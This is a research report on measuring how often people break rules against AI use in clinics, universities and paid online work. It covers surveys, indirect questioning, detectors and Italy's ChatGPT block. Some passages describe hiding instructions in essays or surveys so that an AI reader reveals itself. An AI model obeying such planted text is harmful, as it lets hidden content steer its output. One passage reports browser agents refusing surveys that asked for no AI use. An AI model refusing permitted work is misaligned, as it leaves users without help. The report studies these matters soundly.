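The most alarming headline, Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*, came from a survey by Wolters Kluwer. The 57% combines the 17% who had used such a tool with 40% who, according to BenefitsPRO's *Unsanctioned AI tool usage surges in health care amid staff burnout* (2026), had encountered one but not used it. Administrators were slightly more likely than doctors to have used one (19% against 15%). The more worrying figure is that about one in ten of all respondents had used one for direct patient care. As in the office surveys, though, unauthorised use is not necessarily a breach.

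The same doubt applies to the 15% of GPs who obtained their own tools (11% use only those, and 4% also use tools from their practice). RCGP's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* (2025), the professional body's statement on the results, describes a "wild west" in which GPs choose tools without consistent national guidance. A GP who owns the practice may also be entitled to approve the tool.

Bagla and colleagues had by far the highest response rate, at 77%. Between 51% and 74% of the whole team used AI, depending on how many of the 16 clinicians who didn't reply used it. More than half of the respondents used OpenEvidence, a tool that answers medical questions from published research, and only four used ChatGPT. Seven of the 18 non-users said AI was not endorsed by the hospital or not available through its systems, so some clinicians may have abstained because there was no endorsed tool.

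Carter recruited nurses from an online survey panel, so their AI use may be unusually high. The published odds ratios imply that about 77% of nurses whose workplace had an AI policy had used AI, compared with 63% of those whose workplace had none and 44% of those who didn't know. The difference between nurses with a policy and those without one disappeared once Carter adjusted for training, support from supervisors and other factors. The 77% doesn't measure breaches, because the policies may have allowed the use and Carter did not ask whether nurses followed them.

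Some of the nurses' answers also contradict each other. Of the 394 who said they had not used AI for work in the past 12 months, 40 said elsewhere that they used it for clinical tasks at least weekly. Carter attributes this to the second question having no fixed time period, but anyone who uses AI every week has used it in the past year. Since about a tenth of those who denied using AI contradicted themselves about ordinary use, a breach rate of only a few percent in a survey may mostly reflect careless answers.

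### NHS England's order on AI scribes

The best-documented action by a health authority concerns AI scribes, which record and transcribe a consultation, then draft a summary for the patient's record. In April 2025, NHS England promoted their benefits and set minimum standards for them. Its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* is for organisations that adopt a product, not individuals who want to use one without supervision.

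In a letter of 9 June seen by Sky News, Alec Price-Forbes, the national chief clinical information officer, told health service organisations that some non-compliant products were "still being widely used in clinical practice" (Newsio, 2025). The *BMJ*, as quoted on the online health information forum HIFA, reported that staff had to immediately stop using any tool that was not registered for medical use.

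According to a summary by SSLMCs, which represents local GPs, any scribe that summarises consultations had to be registered as a medical device in at least the lowest class, and the organisation had to complete a clinical safety assessment and a data protection assessment before using it. These requirements come from device law, privacy law and the health service's own safety standards. NHS England also warned that the local hospital trust, GP practice or individual clinician would be liable for non-compliant use, according to Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025).

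The published extracts from the letter do not explain how NHS England knew that such use was widespread. They mention that suppliers were approaching health service organisations and that many of these suppliers had not met basic requirements, but they do not mention a survey, audit or count. NHS England could establish that a product was unregistered without knowing how many clinicians used it, so nobody can calculate a breach rate from the word "widely".

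A tool's approval is also a poor guide to whether its use breached the order. A GP who used a scribe supplied by the practice would have breached the order if the practice had skipped the safety assessment. The 13% of GPs in Nuffield Trust's survey who used only tools from their practice could therefore include some who breached it, and some of the 15% who found their own tools could have complied.

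In January 2026, seven months after the letter, NHS England opened a registry of suppliers to help organisations choose a scribe, and promised further guidance and templates during 2026 and 2027. That same month, Essex LMC's *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026) still warned GPs that many suppliers approaching them had not shown that they met the requirements.

Meanwhile, the use of AI scribes had grown quickly. Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues (2026) repeated the GP survey in January 2026 for *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*. Of the 1,004 GPs surveyed, 242 (24%) had used Heidi Health, a scribe, compared with 44 of 1,005 (4%) in 2025. Part of that rise may come from the questionnaire, since GPs had to write in the name in 2025 but apparently could tick it in 2026. The share who had used generative AI in clinical practice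 rose to 52%, from 25% in 2025 and 20% in February 2024, when Blease, Locher and colleagues (2024) ran the first survey for *Generative artificial intelligence in primary care*.

Only 1,116 (12%) of the 9,392 GPs who logged in to the website during the 2026 survey opened the questionnaire, so the 52% may be too high if GPs who use AI were more willing to answer.

This evidence does not show that GPs defied the order. The order applied only to non-compliant products, and suppliers may have obtained registration in the meantime, so scribe use could have grown while breaches fell. To measure breaches, NHS England would have to ask practices which product they use and whether they completed both assessments. It does not appear to have published such a count, before the order or since.

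### Why medical records are hard to examine

Researchers have found AI text in peer reviews and court filings by running detectors on thousands of them. There seem to be no published studies that do this with real clinical notes or messages to patients, although researchers have built detectors for the purpose.

In the study *The detectability paradox*, clinical experts could tell AI-written medical reports in English and French from human-written ones with only 60% accuracy. A program trained on the reports' vocabulary reached 98%. The researchers generated the AI reports themselves, and AI text that clinicians have edited would be harder to detect.

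General-purpose detectors work poorly on clinical writing. A team that built a detector from 14,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports told DOTmed, a trade publication, that general-purpose detectors are unreliable on radiology reports because the reports have a specialised structure, vocabulary and style. Many notes also start from a template or repeat parts of an earlier note, so much of the text may not be the clinician's own wording. Researchers could measure false positives on notes from before ChatGPT, but they would need a separate measurement for each specialty and each hospital's templates.

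Approved AI is a greater problem for detection. Of the GPs who used AI in the 2026 survey, 41% had used it to document consultations as they happened. If the employer has approved the AI scribe, its text is permitted, but a detector can't distinguish it from text a doctor got by pasting the patient's history into a public chatbot.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 notes, of which an approved scribe drafted 3,000, a forbidden chatbot drafted 300 and clinicians wrote the other 6,700 unaided. A detector that flags 90% of AI text and 1% of human text would flag 3,037 notes, and only 270 of them (9%) would be breaches. If the record system marked every note from the approved scribe, the hospital could exclude those, and 270 of the remaining 337 flagged notes (80%) would be breaches. Hospitals therefore need a record of permitted AI use before they can measure forbidden use.

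Confidentiality also limits who can check patients' notes for AI use. Outside researchers can't download the notes as they can court filings. Sending them to a commercial detector could break the same privacy rules as sending them to a chatbot, so the detector would have to run inside the hospital's own systems. Even then, it would miss AI advice that leaves no trace in the note, and 28% of the GPs who used AI in the 2026 survey had used it to suggest possible diagnoses.

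### How a hospital could measure breaches

Hospital network logs could record some of the AI use that leaves no trace in clinical notes, but there also seem to be no published studies of unapproved AI based on such logs. *Health system-wide access to generative artificial intelligence*, by Malhotra, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, examines how staff at NYU Langone Health in New York used the hospital's own secure AI system, not unapproved tools. Logs from hospital computers would miss much of the use that Petersson and colleagues found in Sweden, where physicians mostly used ChatGPT through personal accounts on private devices.

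A hospital could measure compliance by combining computer logs with an anonymous survey. It would need a written ban on entering patient information into public chatbots, and software that checks what staff paste into websites on hospital computers. Researchers would receive only totals from the logs. They would ask the same clinicians whether they knew about the ban and whether they had entered patient information into a public chatbot in the past month. The survey would ask about entries on hospital computers and on clinicians' own phones separately.

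Suppose the logs show that 12% of clinicians did this on a hospital computer, but only 8% admit it in the survey. Another 10% admit doing it only on their phones. If two-thirds of those who broke the rule on hospital computers admitted it (8/12), and people are equally candid about their phones, the breach rate is

12% + 10% / (8/12) = 27%

The survey alone would have given an estimate of 18%, and the logs alone 12%. The combined estimate is still too low if the software misses patient information that staff have reworded, and staff may be less candid about using AI on a phone that nobody monitors.

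Hospitals have a reason to avoid studying unapproved AI use, because a hospital that discovers staff have entered patient data into a public chatbot may have to notify a regulator and the patients. Researchers would probably need to agree in advance with the hospital and the regulator on how to handle what they find.

The same logs could test a common explanation for unapproved use, which is that staff turn to public AI tools because they lack an approved one. Rader and Brownstein (2026) argue in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility* that physicians are adopting AI tools faster than health systems can evaluate them. A hospital about to introduce an approved chatbot could first give it to a randomly chosen half of its departments, while keeping the ban on public chatbots everywhere. If staff in those departments then enter less patient information into public chatbots than staff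 in the others, the lack of an approved tool was causing some of the breaches.

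## Classrooms: asking about cheating without exposing the person who answers

Universities depend more than hospitals on asking people whether they broke the rules. Hospitals can log what staff do on hospital computers, but students write most of their coursework on their own laptops. Students who admit to cheating risk failing a course or worse. Some researchers have therefore used indirect questioning, which lets them estimate how many people cheated without learning who did.

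### Berkeley Law's ban

In May 2026 the law school of the University of California, Berkeley, announced a ban on most AI use by its 1,120 students, effective that summer, according to California Courts' *UC Berkeley Law School bans most AI use following plagiarism issues* (2026). The rule, quoted in Clio's *Inside Berkeley Law’s New AI Policy*, bars students from using AI to conceptualise, outline, draft, revise, translate or edit any work they submit for credit. They also may not use it for any purpose in an exam, or upload readings, slides or recordings to an AI system. For papers, they may use it only to find sources such as cases and statutes. Professors can authorise more use in courses that teach AI skills, according to Daily Journal's *Berkeley law school adopts sweeping restrictions on student AI use* (2026).

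The school's earlier policy, from 2023, was looser. Hoofnagle, one of the new rule's main authors, said the old one had become "too liberal" now that a model can write a whole research paper, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *In Banning AI, Is Berkeley Law Shortchanging Its Students* (2026). Seth Chandler, a law professor in Houston, called the new policy "awful" and urged other schools not to copy it (TaxProf Blog's *UC Berkeley Law School Cracks Down on AI* (2026) reprints part of his argument). TaxProf Blog's *UC Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) found that almost everyone on both sides thought enforcement would be "difficult if not impossible".

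A survey could find breaches that leave no AI text in the essay, such as asking an LLM for an outline, but its questions would have to be specifically about coursework. Hicks cites a poll in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI on the job in 2026. Berkeley's coursework rule doesn't forbid that, so the school would learn very little from a general question about AI use.

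### Randomised response

In *Randomized Response* (1965), Warner proposed letting chance decide which statement a person responds to. *Do they really wash their hands?* describes a version that uses a spinner the interviewer can't see. In a classroom, the spinner would land with probability p on "I used AI on work where it was forbidden" and otherwise on "I did not use AI on work where it was forbidden". The student says only "true" or "false". An answer of "true" could come from a student who broke the ban and got the first statement, or from one who followed it and got the second.

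The researcher knows p, so the group's answers have a known make-up:

share of yes = p × rate + (1 − p) × (1 − rate)

Solving for the rate gives

rate = (share of yes + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

If p is 0.75 and 40% of students say yes, the rate is (0.40 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5, or 30%. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction again, with a sensitivity of p and a false positive rate of 1 − p. Here the researcher introduces the errors deliberately and knows their exact size, provided that people follow the instructions.

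The noise has a price. Using the variance formula in *Some Questions on Randomized Response Technique* (2017), the standard error for 1,000 students is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 1,000) / 0.5 ≈ 3.1 percentage points

If everyone answered a direct question honestly, the estimate would have a standard error of 1.4 points. Matching that with the spinner would take about 4,600 students.

The protection is also only partial. In this example, 56% of the students who say yes have cheated, compared with 12.5% of those who say no, so a "yes" is still somewhat incriminating. Moving p closer to 0.5 protects students better but makes the estimate noisier. At 0.5, half the students say yes whatever the true rate is, and the formula divides by zero.

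Later versions apply the same principle with different procedures. In the forced-response version, a random draw determines whether each person must answer truthfully, say yes or say no. In the crosswise model, people get the sensitive question together with a harmless one, such as whether their mother's birthday is in early January, and report only whether their two answers are the same.

### When people don't play along

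This assumes that people understand the instructions and trust them. People who answer at random without reading the instructions say yes half the time, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. If 5% of students have cheated and a tenth of all students answer at random, the spinner method gives an estimate of 9.5%, nearly double the true rate.

Distrust, by contrast, lowers the estimate. An honest student may refuse to say "yes" even when the spinner requires it, because it feels like a confession. If nobody has cheated, 25% of students should say yes. But if a tenth of the students say no whatever the spinner shows, only 22.5% say yes, and the estimated cheating rate is −5%.

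Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, tested three versions on people whose cheating they could measure. More than 6,000 Americans in an online survey played one of two dice games for a $2 bonus, then answered a question about whether they had reported the result honestly. In the first game, players privately guessed a roll and afterwards said whether they had been right. One guess in six should be right, so the number of wins claimed beyond that showed that about 25% had cheated.

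Only 10% of those cheats admitted it when asked directly. The forced-response version did no better, and a version that sends some people to an unrelated question got 15% to admit it, a difference that could be due to chance. The crosswise model got nearly 30% of the cheats to confess, but it also produced false confessions from about 11% of the honest players. In the second game, where the computer recorded the roll and only about 5% cheated, direct questioning gave roughly the right rate. The crosswise estimate was about eight points too high, and the forced-response estimate was slightly negative.

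So a higher estimate isn't necessarily a better one, although researchers usually treat it that way. In *More than random responding*, Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022) argue that random answers don't explain the crosswise model's higher estimates. Even if they are right about their own respondents, the dice games show that the method can go badly wrong when the behaviour is rare.

### List experiments

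A list experiment doesn't need a spinner. The researcher randomly splits students into two groups and asks each student how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. Both groups get the same list, except that one group's has an extra statement saying that the student has cheated. Since the groups should otherwise be alike, the difference between their average counts estimates the share of students who cheated.

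Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this method with undergraduates at Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam in May 2023. The four harmless statements included having received a top mark and planning to take summer courses, and the fifth was about having cheated in assignments or tests with ChatGPT. Students with the short list counted 1.821 true statements on average and those with the long list 2.058, so an estimated 23.7% had cheated with ChatGPT.

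The list experiment is even noisier than the spinner, because answers to the harmless statements vary widely between students. With 924 students, the standard error was 6.8 points. A direct question, answered honestly, would have been as precise with about 40 students. Even if every student at Berkeley Law took part in a list experiment like this one, the margin of error would be about 12 points either way.

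Researchers can get more information from each person with a double list, in which everyone counts the statements that apply to them on two lists, only one of which includes the sensitive statement. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) uses this design and averages the estimates from the two lists.

The method protects people unless all the statements are true of them, in which case the count reveals every answer. Nguyen and Goto chose harmless statements so that few people would accept all of them or reject all of them. *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* (Newton, 2025) used a list of seven statements and offered "0 or 7" as a single answer, so that a student who had done everything on the list looked the same as one who had done nothing.

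People also misread the task. In Newton's pilot, an attention check listed statements of which only the fifth was true. Many participants answered "5", the position of the true statement in the list, instead of "1", the count of true statements. Newton reworded the instructions and left the pilot out of the list estimate.

### Direct and indirect answers side by side

Both studies also asked the group with the shorter list directly about cheating. In August 2024, Newton recruited British undergraduates in their second year or above from a paid, anonymous online panel.

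| Question | Asked directly | List experiment | Standard error of the list estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam: had cheated with ChatGPT | 9.6% | 23.7% | 6.8 points |
| Vietnam: intended to cheat with ChatGPT | 22.5% | 21.6% | 6.9 points |
| Britain: had used AI to cheat in the last 12 months | 8.9% | 21.9% | 6.5 points |

In each country, the list estimate of past cheating is more than twice the direct estimate, but each gap is only about two standard errors, barely enough to rule out chance. Combining the gaps gives stronger evidence, with a precision-weighted average of 13.5 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 23. Students probably conceal cheating, but how much they conceal is very uncertain.

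Careless answers seem unlikely to explain the gap. In Vietnam, a student choosing at random would average 2 on the short list and 2.5 on the long one, which again pulls the estimate towards 50%. But about 35% of the students would have had to answer like this to turn a true 9.6% into 23.7%, which seems too many. Newton's design is even less likely to overestimate cheating because of careless answers. It counted "0 or 7" as zero, so random answers would have had the same average in both groups and pulled the estimate down.

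The question about intentions also shows that the list doesn't inflate every estimate, because students admitted to planning to cheat about as often when asked directly as in the list. More than twice as many students admitted to planning to cheat as to having cheated, which is odd, but a university can punish students only for having cheated.

Some of the gap in Newton's results may also reflect doubt about the rules rather than concealment. The direct question offered a third answer, "I used them, but I don't know if it was cheating", which 9.4% of students chose. The list had no such option. If all of these students would have counted the statement as true, the direct figure comparable with the list's 21.9% is 18.3%, which leaves a gap of only 3.6 percentage points.

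Nguyen and Goto's subgroup comparisons deserve much less trust. They report that 30.1% of newly enrolled men had cheated and that the gap between newly enrolled men and women was 40.1 points, which makes the estimate for the women −10%. The paper describes this as no proof of cheating, but a negative estimate is a sign that the groups were too small for the method.

A far larger study by Igor Chirikov and colleagues, which also used an indirect method, got a lower figure. It surveyed more than 95,000 students at 20 American public research universities in spring 2024. At least 9% of those who used AI said they had used it to cheat, Chirikov told Kapoor of UC Berkeley. About two-thirds of the students used AI, so roughly 6% of all students had used it to cheat. Newton's list estimate for AI users was 26.4%, and even the lower end of its confidence interval, about 12%, is above Chirikov's 9%.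 Chirikov calls the 9% conservative and says the survey already feels like it is "from a past life". The cheating rate was 26% among daily AI users and 7% among monthly users, though that doesn't show that frequent use leads to cheating.

Universities formally investigate far fewer students than this. Turnitin's *What 2025 generative AI trends reveal about student behavior* puts AI misconduct investigations at 5.1 per 1,000 students. If that rate applied to Newton's population, there would be one investigation for every 17 students who admit cheating when asked directly, and one for every 43 who cheated according to the list estimate.

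### Whose definition of cheating

These percentages are the shares of students who think they cheated, which can differ from the shares who broke the rules. The schools in Vietnam tell students each semester that they prohibit cheating, including with AI, and that students fail the subject for a first offence and are expelled for repeated offences. But the survey let students decide what counted as cheating, as did Newton's survey, which covered universities with different rules.

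About 85% of Newton's respondents said they knew their university's rules, but their descriptions of what they had done cast some doubt on this. A dyslexic student who had AI turn their own notes into a first draft called this cheating "by technicality". Another respondent had ChatGPT write an essay plan and said it wasn't cheating. Both would have breached Berkeley Law's rule, but the second might not have breached a rule that allows help with planning.

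A better question names both the act and the rule it breaks. Reiter, Joerling and colleagues (2025), in *Student (Mis)Use of Generative AI Tools for University-Related Tasks*, used randomised response to ask specifically about unauthorised use of AI in exams. Yang (2026), in *Generative AI-related academic misconduct among medical students*, counted AI-generated work that students had submitted without the required disclosure, and kept AI answers in assessments separate because of the question of whether they were authorised.

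Researchers at Edinburgh Napier University asked students about forbidden AI use. Of the students who used AI in their degree, 67% said they would not use it for an assessment if told not to, according to Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds*. Only 5.2% of habitual users admitted to using it "most of the time" or "always" when they knew they weren't allowed to. Because the researchers asked directly, students had the usual incentive to deny breaking the rules.

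Figures for AI use in general are much higher. The Dallas Express article *UC Berkeley Law Bans AI for Student Work* cites a 2026 survey in which 94% of British undergraduates used generative AI to help with assessed work, which many courses allow.

### Teachers

A teacher under a ban on AI grading breaks it by pasting a student's essay into a chatbot and asking for a mark. The evidence on teachers is mostly about something broader. *It's not approved, but many, like myself, ignore the rule* (2025) surveyed American school and university instructors, and then system administrators, about unapproved technology of every kind. The title describes a breach quite frankly, but the survey wasn't limited to AI, let alone to grading. (Its last question also contained a hidden instruction to catch respondents who had an AI fill in the form.)

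*Are they just delegating?* (Albers, Strauß and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in 20 countries in which 41% of university teachers used AI at least monthly and about a third had never used it. In the paper's own German samples, teachers used AI somewhat less than students did. These results measure AI use, whether or not it broke a rule.

Teachers' behaviour may still affect whether students comply. Students surveyed by Albers and colleagues overestimated how much their teachers used AI, and the researchers suggest that students who do so may feel more justified in using AI themselves.

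Indirect questioning would work on teachers as well, but researchers would have to pool many schools with the same ban. In a single school with 40 teachers, the spinner described above would give a standard error of about 15 points. Written feedback might also reveal AI use. A school could borrow ICML's method and hide an instruction in a few sample essays telling any AI that reads them to use certain phrases. It would then check teachers' comments for those phrases. This would miss teachers who asked AI only for a mark, because a mark on its own leaves no trace of AI.

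### Slipping AI answers past the markers

Universities can also test whether their markers detect AI-written work. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading submitted AI-written exam answers under the names of invented students, without telling the markers. The markers failed to detect 94% of these answers.

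The researchers wrote every one of those submissions with AI, so the 94% doesn't measure how much students cheat, though people sometimes cite it that way. They measured the sensitivity of ordinary marking, which was about 6% for unedited answers from the models of the time. Newer models write better, but markers are also more suspicious now, so the sensitivity today could be higher or lower.

A sensitivity this low makes markers' suspicions nearly useless for estimating a breach rate. Suppose markers flag 1% of exam scripts and their sensitivity is 6%. If they never flag an honest script, the breach rate is 1 / 6, or about 17%. If they flag 0.5% of honest scripts, it is (1 − 0.5) / (6 − 0.5), or about 9%.

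Newton summarises other blind studies which also found that human markers struggle to spot ChatGPT's essays, and that these essays do as well as students' own or better. Markers who suspect AI often lack the confidence to start a misconduct case. Chirikov points out that teachers have no original to compare AI text with, as they usually do in a plagiarism case.

### False accusations

That hesitation protects honest students. Over a degree with 30 assignments, an independent 1% risk of a false flag on each gives an honest student a 26% chance of at least one. The student then has to prove they didn't cheat, and could fail the course or be expelled. Newton considers the risk of false positives unacceptably high because nobody can independently verify a detector's output.

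Fear of accusation changes what students do even when nobody accuses them. In a 2025 survey that Newton cites, 54% of British students said that fear of being accused of cheating put them off using AI tools, presumably even for uses their university allows. Albers and colleagues describe an interview study in which students also feared punishment for admitting to AI use, which is a problem for rules that require them to disclose it.

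The best-known evidence that AI detectors are unfair concerns people who write in a second language. Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). On average, the detectors wrongly flagged as AI-written 61% of 91 essays from an English test for foreign students, but very few essays by American schoolchildren. Detectors at that time treated predictable wording as a sign of AI writing, and people with smaller vocabularies tend to write more predictably.

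Jiang, Hao and colleagues re-examined whether detectors are biased against non-native speakers in *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment* (2024), using essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Their detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no such bias, so it isn't inevitable. But they built the detectors themselves and trained them on this kind of essay, so the product a particular university has bought could still be biased. The 61% figure is out of date for current detectors, but it is still a good reason to ask a vendor for error rates on second-language writing before accusing anybody.

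### Supervised exams

The other option is to watch students while they work. TU Wien's *Adjustment of the examination format* recommends that teachers who want to prohibit AI hold an oral exam, a handwritten exam, or a secure on-site digital exam. Otherwise, they should allow AI, perhaps with restrictions, and require students to label the text it generated.

That would be a big change for most universities. In Newton's survey, 91% of students were assessed on written coursework such as essays, which made up more than half of their assessment on average. More than half of all respondents had also taken unsupervised online exams.

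Comparing marks for supervised and unsupervised work can show how much the unsupervised marks depend on AI. Chirikov examined the marks of more than 500,000 students at a Texas university between 2018 and 2025 and found that A grades had risen by nearly a third in some courses since ChatGPT's release. The rise was most common in courses where students did written tasks at home, according to Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* (2026). Some of those courses may have allowed AI.

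Serrano, a professor at Brown University who suspected mass cheating, held an exam in person. According to The Next Web's *‘We cannot choose to become idiots’*, half the apparent knowledge disappeared along with the AI. The result comes from one class in one term, and honest students can also do worse in an exam room, where they have less time and may be nervous. Comparing the drop with the same course's results from before ChatGPT would help to separate the effect of cheating from that of exam conditions. Even then, a fall in the average wouldn't show how many students had cheated, since a few who learned nothing and many who learned slightly less can produce the same average.

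Despite these findings, Chirikov doesn't want universities to assess everything through supervised exams. Such exams test a narrow range of skills in a short time, and some of what universities teach takes weeks of struggling with a problem. For that work, TU Wien's alternative is a disclosure rule under which AI use is labelled. The Federal Court of Canada's experience with disclosure is not encouraging, since it received only a handful of declarations.

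## Paid online workers and national blocks: comparing people with and without a ban

To measure how much AI use a ban prevents, researchers need a comparison group, such as the one ICML created by randomly assigning some reviewers to its two policies. Other researchers have run similar experiments on people who do small paid tasks online. Comparisons between countries are rougher. Italy lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, and its maker, OpenAI, did not offer it in China or Russia.

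### Recognising AI in a paid summary

Researchers often recruit people through websites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific, where anyone can earn small sums by answering surveys or processing text. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid MTurk workers $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They took the task from an older study of how information gets lost when people retell it, for which AI answers would have been worthless. Their instructions did not mention AI, so the results measure AI use rather than breaches of a ban.

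The detector GPTZero identified only six of ten summaries that the researchers had ChatGPT write, so they trained their own classifier for this task. Its human examples were the original abstracts and 128 summaries from the older study, which predated ChatGPT. Its AI examples were 320 summaries that ChatGPT wrote from the workers' instructions. In tests, the classifier was about 97% accurate, even on abstracts that were not in its training data. It labelled 21 of the workers' 46 summaries (46%) as AI-written when the threshold was a probability above 50%, and 15 (33%) when the researchers raised the threshold to 98%.

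The web page also recorded what workers typed and pasted, which the researchers used to check the classifier. Five workers wrote their summaries without pasting, and the classifier labelled all five as human. This is weak evidence that the classifier rarely mislabels human writing, because one that wrongly flagged 45% of human summaries would still label all five correctly about one time in 20. Pasting alone is also weak evidence of AI use, since workers pasted sentences from the abstract they were summarising. The researchers therefore looked for pasted summaries that shared almost no text with the abstract, and the classifier flagged 10 of the 13 they found.

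### A request and an obstacle

In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine versions of the same task (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). They gave a third of the workers no instruction about AI and asked another third to write "in your own words". They told the rest not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, and said they would be monitoring. Within each third, some workers saw the task's abstract as ordinary text, some saw it as an image, and some used a page that disabled copying and pasting.

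The table gives the estimated share of AI-written summaries, which is the average of the probabilities that the classifier assigned.

| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Told not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Only the bottom row contains breach rates. Each worker wrote one summary, so the rates per person and per document are the same.

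Averaged over the other conditions, telling workers not to use AI lowered the share by 5.8 percentage points. Showing the abstract as an image lowered it by 7.6 points, and disabling pasting lowered it by 7.0. The hint about using their own words changed the share by only 1.9 points, which could be chance. An explicit ban combined with disabled pasting reduced the share from 27.6% to 15.8%, a fall of 43%.

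As at ICML, the test may not work equally well in every group. Workers who can't paste have to retype the AI's text and may shorten or reword it, and workers who expect monitoring have a reason to disguise their AI use. Both would make the measures look more effective than they were.

False positives have the opposite effect on the percentage fall. In an earlier round on Prolific, the classifier flagged 9% of the summaries whose authors had copied nothing. If those were all mistakes, and the same error rate applied here, the true fall would be

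(27.6 − 15.8) / (27.6 − 9) ≈ 63%

Among workers who faced no obstacle to using AI, the share who admitted using it fell from 15.8% to 3.0% when the researchers asked them not to, which suggests that the request prevented four-fifths of AI use. The classifier's figures for the same two groups suggest that it prevented about an eighth. As at ICML, a ban seems to have reduced admissions much more than use. Workers hid their AI use even though the researchers had promised to pay everyone regardless of their answers. Of the 31 workers who had finished impossibly fast or pasted the blank lines that ChatGPT's website added to copied text, only 11 admitted using AI.

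Among summaries that the classifier labelled as human, those by workers told not to use AI kept fewer of the abstract's key terms. This may mean that the ban also made the work worse. But AI summaries generally kept more of these terms, so the ban may instead have reduced the number of AI summaries mislabelled as human. In that case, it prevented more AI use than the table shows.

### Survey respondents in 2025 and 2026

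The 2023 figures are a poor guide to paid research in general because summarising a medical abstract is tedious for a person and easy for an LLM. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) tested a more typical job, a five-minute survey about drones and privacy. They counted participants as suspected AI users if they copied the survey's text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI.

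By this measure, 8% of 50 Prolific participants used AI, compared with 83.7% of 49 on MTurk. The 49 MTurk participants may not all be separate people, because 40.8% of them had closely related internet addresses, which can be a sign of coordination. These versions of the survey did not forbid AI, so neither figure is a breach rate.

Another 50 Prolific participants first saw a page asking them to agree to complete the survey without AI. None of them met the criteria, compared with four in the other group. That is encouraging, but chance alone would put all four AI users in the same group about 12% of the time. With 50 participants, a true breach rate of nearly 6% could also produce no detections.

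Xu and Malkin also tried disabling pasting on MTurk. They estimate that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI. This does not establish that AI use fell from 83.7%, because disabling pasting also removed the main evidence of AI use. Some participants apparently switched off the page's recording script, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies.

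A request not to use AI can also lead AI programs to refuse a survey. In February 2026, the researchers tested browser agents, AI programs that operate a website for the user. Anthropic's Claude agent completed the ordinary survey in 17 of 30 attempts but refused all 30 times when the survey included this request. Completions by Perplexity's agent fell from 21 to seven, and Google's Gemini refused every version. A participant who wanted to break the rule could still copy the questions into a chatbot.

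Chat records are more direct evidence of AI use than pasting. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to the work they had submitted on Prolific. AI-assisted work was rare and came mostly from a few people. Earlier estimates, according to the paper, ranged from 0% to 35%, partly because researchers sometimes chose tasks that invite AI use. The histories don't show use of other chatbots, and the count includes AI use that the task allowed, so it is not a breach rate either.

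### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy, and OpenAI cut off users in Italy until 28 April. The order applied only to OpenAI, so Italians who got around the block violated OpenAI's terms at most. Researchers can therefore use the episode to study how well a block works, but not to estimate how often people break a ban.

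Economists studied Italy's block by comparing software developers there with those in neighbouring countries, using their public activity on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code. This method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change elsewhere from the change in Italy. If the share of developers active on a given day fell from 24% to 21% in Italy and from 23% to 22% elsewhere, the estimated effect of the block would be a drop of 2 percentage points. The method assumes that, without the block, activity in Italy would have changed by as much as it did elsewhere. A local holiday or strike in the same week would break that assumption.

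The first result came within weeks, when *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian developers' output had halved for two working days. Output here meant new software releases by developers who listed an employer or other organisation. Such releases are rare, so halving them was a fall of only 1.2 percentage points, and total activity did not clearly change.

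The economists later replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which studied more than 36,000 developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain and found that the block had no significant overall effect on output. Less experienced developers were active slightly more often without ChatGPT, perhaps because its mistakes had been slowing them down. Because the block came a week before Easter, the economists repeated the analysis for the week before Easter 2022 and found no similar pattern.

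Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached a different conclusion from the same block. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and found that output fell by 6.4% while ChatGPT was unavailable. They also found that access to ChatGPT helped novices' productivity most, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. The longer period doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues estimate a larger fall, of 8.7%, for the first week alone. The two teams measured output differently and chose different comparison countries, and it is unclear which result is closer to the truth.

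Even an undisputed fall in output would not show how many people bypassed the block. Suppose that half of all developers relied on ChatGPT. An average fall of 6.4% could mean that all of these users lost access and produced about 13% less, or that half of them kept access and the other half produced about 26% less. If ChatGPT made no difference to output, even a completely effective block would not change it measurably.

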